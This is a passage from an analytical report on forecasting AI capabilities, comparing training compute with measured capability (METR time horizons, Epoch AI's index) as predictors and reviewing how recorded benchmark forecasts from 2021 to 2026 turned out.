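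Within a few weeks, the larger set was nearly saturated, according to METR's February progress report (METR 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR after writing the *Biological Anchors* report, described the resulting uncertainty in March. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the two ends of that interval are about 16 months of progress apart. The interval is wide because locating the 50 percent point requires failures as well as successes, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein had publicly warned that the noise was extreme.

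In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

METR responded with another set of tasks, including some that would take people far longer than those in the earlier sets. Kinniment and colleagues used it for their update of 20 November 2026. Citing an article in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model would reach one month of work seven to eight months after GPT-6 Astra, in the spring of 2027. That is about two years before the central estimate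 of Kwa and colleagues, and close to the date they got from the faster trend of 2024 and 2025.

Timing people on such tasks is expensive. One attempt at a one-month task costs a month of a professional's salary, and METR would need several successful attempts to get a usable average. As tasks get longer, the scale will probably depend more on estimated times.

The November update also covers work that a program can't score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can't score the choice of a research direction either. That choice may take an experienced scientist only an afternoon, but a model with a time horizon of a week could still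 fail at it.

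## Training compute and measured capability compared as predictors

METR has to keep adding longer tasks, and timing people on them, to measure more capable models. By contrast, a training run of 10^28 FLOP is as easy to place on the compute scale as one of 10^22, and doing so requires no new test.

### The case for compute

Compute also has a much longer record than any benchmark. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) cites earlier research that traces this record back to 1952. The compute used to train milestone systems doubled about every 18 months until 2010, and about every six months from then until 2022. Its future growth depends on chip production and spending, which people already forecast for other purposes. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who use compute-based models have to state their assumptions, so others can examine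 them.

Past growth in training compute can also be a poor guide to future growth. A forecaster in 2010 who extended the 18-month doubling to 2022 would have expected compute to grow 256-fold, whereas doubling every six months over those twelve years gives a factor of almost 17 million.

Epoch AI writes in its description of the GATE model that "few factors rival compute" in predictive power once forecasters adjust compute for better software. It cites scaling laws and studies finding that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 to 16 months. It also cites a 1976 forecast by Hans Moravec, who estimated that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision of the day. Closing that gap would take about 21 doublings, or roughly 40 years if computing power doubles every two years, which pointed to human-level vision around 2016.

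Moravec's forecast deserves some weight, because very few 40-year forecasts come close to being right, and no benchmark of the 1970s could have supported such a long-range forecast. But it is a single success that people picked out afterwards. Newer trend data have already moved the AGI date in Cotra's similar forecast about two decades earlier.

Adjusting for software is also complicated because a single efficiency figure combines advances that lead to better models with advances that, as Epoch AI acknowledges, mainly make existing capabilities cheaper. For example, distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, can greatly reduce the cost of matching the best current model without doing much to produce a better one.

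Training compute also leaves out the compute that a model uses while it works, known as inference compute. GATE includes it with the formula

C_total = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where C_T is the training compute, ι is how many times the normal amount of inference compute the model uses, and m is between about 1 and 2. Take a model trained with 10^30 FLOP that uses 100 times the normal amount. If m is 2, it is as capable as a model trained with 10^31 FLOP, and if m is 1, with 10^32. A forecaster who counts only training compute would therefore underestimate the system by a factor of 10 to 100. The substitution has limits, since Epoch AI thinks extra inference can rarely make up for more than a few factors of ten.

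### The case for measured capability

Measured capability is closer than training compute to what forecasters want to know. A test result reflects every source of improvement, including better algorithms, better data and training methods that companies keep secret. Testers can also measure a model without knowing how its developer built it.

Recent pretraining loss figures show how much a measure taken early in training can miss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend since GPT-3.5. He proposed that AI companies use loss, among other measurements, to set common limits on development. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's loss curve and a list of drawbacks. A Japanese summary of that reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on a capability index.

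| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A lower loss means a model predicts text better. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite similar losses.

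The gap between GPT-4o and o1 must come largely from what happened after pretraining, above all reinforcement learning. This is a problem for predictions based on loss or on compute counts that stop at pretraining. It is less of a problem for a full count of compute, which would include reinforcement learning, but outsiders rarely have one.

### Predicting scores from compute, dates and other scores

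David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) tested how well training compute predicts scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. Owen also found prediction especially hard for tests on which scores had not yet started to rise. Compute is thus a better predictor of general progress than of when models will master a particular new test.

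In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied about 100 public models from different families, which are sets of models that one developer trains in much the same way. Families differ widely in how much capability they get from the same compute, so a single curve relating compute to scores fits them poorly. The researchers instead assumed that all scores depend on a few underlying abilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

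Using this method, the researchers found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from small models. They could also use simpler tests that involve no agents to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents. On all 19 tasks in Kearns's later experiment, predictions from a model's other scores were more accurate than predictions from its size, which supports the same approach.

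Pimpale and colleagues point out, however, that methods based on a model's other scores can't make predictions about a new family until there are test results from it. Extending one family's compute curve instead would underestimate future models, because later families also have better algorithms.

Pimpale and colleagues come closest to a direct contest between the two bases. They used 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science questions and following instructions, among other things. They compared six methods. Two of them go straight from compute or release date to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

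score = σ(ax + b)

where x is the date or the logarithm of compute. The other four first predict a general measure of capability, z, and then convert it into a score:

z = cx + d, score = σ(ez + f)

One of the two capability measures is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

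Developers often train small models on far more data than would be efficient, because small models are cheap to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual pretraining compute with the smallest amount that should have achieved the same loss.

For the backtest, they split the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, with large misses counting more (the root-mean-square error).

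| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of Elo ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| By way of PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Compute was a slightly better predictor than the date when the methods predicted the score directly. Adding a capability measure reduced the error of the date-based forecast by about a third with PC-1 and a quarter with Elo. It reduced the error of the compute-based forecast only slightly with PC-1, and greatly increased it with Elo. The best method used the date and a capability measure, without compute data.

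The two columns average errors over the same benchmarks but not quite the same models, because Pimpale and colleagues counted errors only for models at the frontier and defined the frontier differently for each column. In the date column, a model is at the frontier if no earlier model scored higher, and in the compute column, if no model with less compute scored higher. A small, efficient model released late could therefore count in the compute column but not in the date column.

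The test also favored compute in one way, because it gave each method the true compute of the models it had to predict. A real forecaster would have to predict that compute but would already know the date. However, the compute figures cover only pretraining, which puts compute at a disadvantage for models with a lot of later training. The test included few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only about two months, so a difference of two or three points between methods could easily disappear in a larger study.

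A separate test used all the models, not just those at the frontier, and measured how well each quantity predicts a model's score when the forecaster already knows that quantity. The errors were 6.8 points for PC-1, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. Release date predicts scores poorly here because strong and weak models often come out in the same month. Compute is therefore a better predictor than release date for an arbitrary model, but a trend over time may still be better for predicting the score of the best model at a future date.

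In another backtest in 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves for extending capability scores over time, but it did not test them against predictions based on compute.

### Fifty years of inputs and outputs

Two months is a very short test period for anyone interested in the 2030s. Douglas and Verstyuk cover about five decades, although they explain past progress and do not test forecasts. They use a formula that economists apply to the output of whole industries:

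Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is the output of AI research, K the stock of computing power, L the number of researchers and A a constant. The measures of output include papers, patents, chess ratings and an index built from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset.

About 80 percent of the value produced in the American research industry goes to employees. Economic theory then implies that α is 0.2, a value that was not chosen to fit these data. Doubling the computing power therefore raises output by 15 percent, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74 percent. In this account, compute has still been the main driver of progress because it has grown so much faster than the workforce.

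Computing power doubled about every two years. By the formula, if the number of researchers stays the same, output should then double every ten years, which is about how fast papers and patents grew. The benchmark index doubled much faster, every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that the compute devoted to AI grew faster than computing power as a whole. If AI compute doubled every six months, as the training compute of milestone systems did, output should double every two and a half years by the same formula.

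This result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The formula accounts for 73 percent of the variation in the benchmark index over 14 yearly observations, but almost any two steadily rising quantities would match fairly well. The value of α may also be wrong for AI companies, which spend heavily on chips. For the American economy as a whole, α is about 0.45, and with that value a two-year doubling of computing power would double output every 4.4 years.

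A forecaster who uses this formula needs to predict the number of researchers as well as the amount of compute. That will become harder as AI systems do more of the research, because the forecaster will have to decide how many human researchers each AI agent counts as.

### How much of the trend compute explains

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability to training compute more directly:

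C = k ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. Capability rises by k each time compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. The term b represents the quality of the algorithms, so a model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same capability.

Training compute has grown while algorithms have improved, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models. The four models in each family share the same algorithms and data but differ in size, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for the other models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. They left out distilled models, whose capability partly comes from the compute used to train a larger model.

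To find the gain in efficiency, suppose that capability stays the same while b rises by 0.297. Then k ln(F) must fall by 0.297, and the necessary compute shrinks by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This is the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The same numbers give a rough idea of how much compute contributed to the trend of 0.55 units a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which is within the range that Sarma and colleagues give, it adds 0.168 × ln(4.5) ≈ 0.25 units a year, or 46 percent of the trend. Better algorithms add the other 0.30. The sum of almost exactly 0.55 does not confirm the model, because b is by definition whatever compute leaves unexplained.

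This calculation is an illustration, and its result depends heavily on k. The next table repeats it with the value from each Llama family.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Share from compute | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 47% | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 54% | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 31% | 20-fold |

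When they include statistical error, Ho and colleagues get a range from no efficiency gain to a 50-fold gain per year. They distrust the Llama 3.1 figures, which are far above most earlier estimates, but find no good reason to exclude them. All three families come from one company. The model also assumes that k is constant, so it can't represent an algorithm that helps large training runs more than small ones.

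Uncertainty about algorithms affects capability forecasts far more than uncertainty about compute, which may be easy to project. Someone who overestimates a future model's compute tenfold overestimates its capability by 0.168 × ln(10) ≈ 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress. The plausible yearly gain from algorithms alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units. Over three years, the two ends of that range differ by 1.2 units, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

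### Evidence from Anthropic

Kaplan, who has access to Anthropic's records, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. He also wrote that outside estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had usually been too high.

The first statement is consistent with the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, in which algorithms contribute slightly more than compute. But "dominated" suggests a larger share than 54 percent and would fit the Llama 3.1 figures better.

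The second statement affects the estimates themselves. If outsiders think a model took three times as much compute as it did, the regression attributes to compute 0.168 × ln(3) ≈ 0.18 units of capability that came from algorithms, or four months of progress. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not change the yearly rates, but if outsiders overestimated mainly the recent models, the true efficiency gain would be larger than sixfold.

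The public still lacks the figures it would need to correct the regression. Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP gives an upper limit but no figures for individual models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that many were far below the limit. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the limit includes training after the first stage. A forecast of the frontier depends mainly on the strongest models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to the post that "most" leaves room for these models, such as Claude Fable and Mythos, to have used more.

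Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The 46 percent in the illustration covers only the direct effect of larger training runs. If companies had much less compute, they would probably find new algorithms more slowly too, so total progress would fall by more than that share suggests.

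### The gaps in the public record

A better comparison would need many systems with both a compute estimate and a measured capability. In a preprint with data up to 12 August 2026, Costa searched for such systems. The sample contains 62 systems, of which 27 are closed (available only through their developers) and 35 have weights anyone can download.

| | METR time horizon | No METR time horizon |
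|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | 7 closed systems | 1 closed and 35 open systems |
| No compute estimate | 19 closed systems | None |

Every system has a training compute estimate or a capability measurement, but only seven have both. None of the closed systems released in 2026 has a compute estimate. The seven systems with both are close together in time, so a line fitted to them would mostly reflect the methods of one period.

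More data of the same kind would not help much, because the companies with the strongest models keep their compute secret, and METR has concentrated on those models. For the same reason, a statistical method that treats the missing values as random would give misleading results. METR or someone else could raise the number of complete pairs from 7 to 42, without the companies' help, by measuring the time horizons of the 35 open systems. Most of those pairs would lie below the frontier, but they would show how capability varies with compute.

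The capability data have their own weakness, because 52 of the 71 quantitative records in the audit (73.2 percent) come from a single METR programme. Costa calculates that the collection is about as diverse as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. If METR's estimates of human working time were systematically wrong, all 52 records would share the error.

Results from different versions of a test are also hard to compare. Seven systems have results on both the old and the new version of METR's task set. Costa fitted a line through the logarithms of their horizons and got a slope of 1.206, with a 95 percent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied all horizons by the same factor. With a slope of 1.206, if one system's horizon is eight times as long as another's on the old version, it is about twelve times as long on the new one. A forecaster who joined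 old and new results without a correction would mistake the change in the test for faster progress.

The slope relating scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depends on the scale used. For the six systems tested on both, it is 0.98 when scores are expressed as log-odds, 1.31 as percentages and 1.98 as logarithms. Costa estimates that, for tests like these, detecting a 10 percent departure from a slope of 1 would take between 23 and 31 systems with scores on both.

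Costa, who wrote the audit alone, chose the systems for a particular analysis, so the percentages describe only that sample. Developers' private records may be much more complete, but outside forecasters have to work with public data, where the shortage is clear. Costa accepts that a forecast based on release dates can still be useful when compute is unknown.

### Whether the two bases are independent

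If forecasts from training compute and from measured capability predicted the same year, we could be more confident in that prediction, but how much more would depend on whether their errors are independent.

Training compute and capability can be measured independently. Counting the arithmetic operations used in training requires no benchmark, and Ho and colleagues calculated their capability scores without using compute or dates. But a forecaster can't use compute to predict capability without first measuring capability.

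Suppose that companies have trained for popular benchmarks in a way that inflates the measured capability trend by 0.1 units a year, so that the true trend is 0.45 units a year. Extending the measured trend would then give dates that are too early. The compute-based forecast would also be too early, because without the inflation b would rise by only 0.197 a year and the efficiency gain would be about threefold instead of sixfold. Agreement between the two forecasts would therefore be little evidence that either is right.

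Adjusted compute is bound to track capability closely in past data, because researchers chose the adjustment to make it do so. That fit is therefore weak evidence for the claim that adjusted compute predicts capability very well. Researchers could test the claim by estimating the efficiency gain from data up to one date and then predicting the capabilities of later models from their compute. Scaling laws are better evidence, since they use raw compute and models trained in the same way, but they cover only one training method at a time.

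Errors in chip statistics can't affect forecasts that extend a trend in measured capability, but a shortage of chips could limit compute, slow that trend, and make the forecasts wrong.

### Short and long forecasts

Measured capability is the better basis for forecasts of up to about a year. It had the smallest errors in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, and the trend that Ho and colleagues extended from September 2024 was only slightly too low a year later. It also works for closed models. Growth in compute is unlikely to change enough to break the trend over such a short period, and companies have usually ordered the chips already.

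Compute becomes a more useful predictor over longer forecast periods, because the main question is then whether the trend can continue. Suppose that from next year training compute only doubles every year instead of growing 4.5-fold, while algorithms improve as before. In the regression by Ho and colleagues, capability would then rise by 0.41 units a year instead of 0.55. After three years, a forecast that extended the old trend would be about 0.41 units too high, or nine months ahead of actual progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a seven-year delay for one-month tasks, so a slowdown could matter much more over a longer period and under other assumptions.

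A capability trend doesn't show such a change until it affects the scores. Someone who follows investment and chip production could anticipate it, but a new training method could badly mislead them, just as reasoning models misled forecasters who looked only at pretraining. For a forecast of five or ten years, it therefore makes sense to take the starting point and recent pace from measured capability, and to use compute to estimate how that pace might change.

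The evidence for this advice is much better for short-term forecasts than for long-term ones. Nobody can yet check a ten-year forecast made from a modern capability index. The long-term compute-based forecasts that can be checked, such as Moravec's, are too few and too different from one another to give an error rate. Even for short-term forecasts, the best comparison uses only 38 models, most of them from before reasoning models became common.

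Companies could supply much of the missing data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute between uses, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. A breakdown by use will not show how much compute went into each model, which the regression needs. If evaluators could publish that figure for past models, including the compute for reinforcement learning, researchers could fit both kinds of forecast to the same early models and score them on the same later ones.

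## How forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Forecasts recorded in advance are a stricter test than backtests, because anyone who runs a backtest already knows what happened and can adjust the method until it fits. Several groups have collected such forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021, and the target dates for many of them have now passed.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. It recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its monthly AI newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, 73 percent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less.

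| Question | Best result at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

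A RE-Bench score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching a human expert's solution. The revenue figures are annualized, meaning one month's revenue times twelve.

The benchmark forecasts were good, given how rapidly scores changed that year. On the four tests scored in percentages, a forecast of no progress would have been wrong by 26 to 48 points. The median forecast was wrong by 20 points on Cybench, 13 on OSWorld, 7 on SWE-bench Verified and less than one on FrontierMath.

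Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70 to 87 percent of these ranges contained the result, compared with only 58 percent for revenue. The benchmark figures are close to the 80 percent expected of well-calibrated forecasters, but everyone was predicting the same few outcomes, so a single surprise could have made most of the ranges wrong at once.

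The median revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey used an outdated starting value. That value, $4.7 billion, relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure may account for roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

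Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated revenue. A post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, reports forecasts that were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and a revenue forecast of about $17 billion.

### Equal skill, different dates

The survey also asked when people expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them expected it by 2030. On the benchmark questions, this half had an average accuracy score of −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later. Higher scores are better, and individual scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39 percent of the time.

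The survey's most important result for predicting when advanced AI will arrive is that the actual benchmark scores did not clearly favor either the group with early dates or the group with later ones, although the early group tended to predict higher scores. People can also agree about future scores and disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that HLMI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards HLMI.

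Suppose two forecasters both expect the record on Epoch AI's capability index, which stood at 174 in November 2026, to keep rising by 14 points a year. One thinks a system that scores 200 could do every job, and the other thinks it would take a score of 400. The first therefore expects such a system in about two years and the second in about sixteen. But they make the same prediction for next year's index, so next year's result can't show which of them is right about the threshold.

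The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But forecasters who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would also support their dates.

### Earlier contests

Forecasts from the early 2020s did much worse. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first set of forecasts with the results in June 2022.

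| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic and professional questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. On MATH, a model called Minerva raised the record from about 7 percent to 50.3 percent on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 percentage points too high instead of 38 too low.

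Low pay probably does not explain the miss, although the prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the top score would be above 50 percent by then.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt had by then made personal forecasts, and the results on MATH and MMLU fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those distributions. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Steinhardt's published reasoning had listed expected sources of improvement. Most of them turned out to matter, but the list omitted the larger amounts of data that bigger models train on.

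Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far off. The median forecast was 72.5 percent, even though Steinhardt had already said publicly that combining the techniques of two existing models should give 74.2 percent.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people for forecasts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions settled. Four were about MATH, MMLU, a reading benchmark called QuALITY, and when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes of these four a probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. For the Olympiad result,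 which came in July 2025, the probabilities were 8.6 and 2.3 percent.

The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate all new technology. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, so this result is weak evidence about how well people forecast benchmark scores in particular.

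The tournament also produced a finding similar to the AI Digest's. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks.

### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Digest's new survey for 2026 closed on 25 January. It covers developments over the whole year, so its final results are not yet known, but many other forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low.

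In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including several of his own. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The record was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent in September 2026. These figures seem to refer to the benchmark's first three tiers, since the 40 percent matches the AI Digest's result. Todd was more optimistic than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

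Todd made the forecast for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump looks smaller when counted in problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and one reader commented that the set had only 15, of which earlier models had together solved three.

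A new model also came close to the panel's year-end forecast for METR's time horizon within weeks. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80 percent reliability to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The same panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That date is consistent with METR's result because the panel's definition of AGI requires a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and METR's tasks cover little of that work.

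Cotra came closer by extending the trend in a combined scale, Epoch AI's index. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the record would reach 169 by the end of the year, starting from 154 and assuming a rise of 15.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in early November, so the forecast was at least five points too low, or about four months of progress at the assumed rate.

Cotra first forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at 50 percent reliability by the end of 2026. Within weeks, after a strong result from Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours. By late November, METR had measured GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week on its new tasks, so the first forecast was too low and the revision may turn out too high.

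### Where the errors came from

Many forecasters extended trends too slowly or did not extend them at all. Some explained their Cybench forecasts mostly by saying that the test seemed hard. Todd assumed a rate halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Todd also thought about gains in percentage points, although a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

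Suppose a score rose from 2 to 4 percent over the past year. Adding two points a year gives 10 percent three years from now. Multiplying the odds of success by the same factor each year, as the S-shaped curves in the capability index do, gives 8, 15 and then 26 percent over the next three years.

Even this method would have underestimated scores on FrontierMath. The record rose from 24 percent at the end of 2024 to 40.7 percent a year later, and another year at that rate would give about 60 percent. Cotra instead calculated that an index score of 169 would imply about 85 percent on the first three tiers, then lowered the forecast to perhaps 80. That was much closer to the actual 94 percent, although Epoch AI's repair of flawed problems in June 2026 may also have raised scores. This is only one case, and Cotra had five more months of data than Todd. But it suggests how better measurement can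 reduce this kind of error, because an index draws on dozens of tests, while one benchmark's curve may have only a few useful points.

New training methods are harder for forecasters to allow for. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the 2025 survey was open, and the FrontierMath record jumped from 2 to about 24 percent. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that later participants were generally more optimistic. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was around 30 percent too low before the announcement and around 10 percent too high after it. The overall median came within a point of the result partly because it combined the earlier and later forecasts.

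Better tests of the older models would probably not have revealed the jump in advance. They can show sooner whether a new method has changed the pace of progress, but forecasters can still read too much into the first results. After o3, Epoch AI's reviewer expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50 percent by the end of 2025.

Reporting incentives affect which results are available. Many participants thought that companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous, but Anthropic published a score of 82 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The model solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic ran, out of 40 in the benchmark. The RE-Bench result came from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and other models might have scored higher. The starting points also depended on who ran the test, since Epoch AI's own evaluations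 gave o3 at most 18.7 percent on FrontierMath. Independent testers could remove much of this error by running all the leading models on the same version of a test at fixed dates. The version matters because benchmarks can change. An update to OSWorld in July 2025, for example, changed most of its tasks.

A forecast can turn out too high because the benchmark limits how high scores can go. Some people predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on its seven problems. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were keeping scores on SWE-bench Verified near 80 percent, because separate analyses had estimated an error rate of only 5 to 10 percent. OpenAI's later audit found about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6 percent, and it would have to pass at least 22 of the faulty ones to reach the forecast of 88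 percent. An earlier audit could have helped forecasters.

The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, however. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Models could still have gained about nine points then by solving more of the sound problems.

The last source of error is misjudging what scores imply about effects, which can make forecasts too high or too low. In the case of open problems in mathematics, forecasters underestimated what success on tests implied. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, that its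 AI agents had found. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, partly on the expectation that AI would find new discoveries harder than difficult problems with known answers.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026) checked ten predictions about practical tasks and found that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than Cotra had expected. Mathematics was far ahead, but AI agents were nowhere near able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether they could manage a child's birthday party. Cotra did not automatically bring forward forecasts for larger milestones, such as the full automation of AI research, because the predicted tasks had to be easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

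To correct this kind of error, forecasters need records of AI's effects, which Epoch AI recommends collecting. More precise benchmark scores would do little to help. Accurate revenue figures would have improved the 2025 forecast even if nobody had understood why revenue was growing so fast.

### How much the record can support

The record is thinner than the number of forecasters suggests. The AI Digest survey had 421 participants but only five benchmark questions, and their errors were probably related, because one strong model can raise several scores at once. If n forecast errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as

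n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

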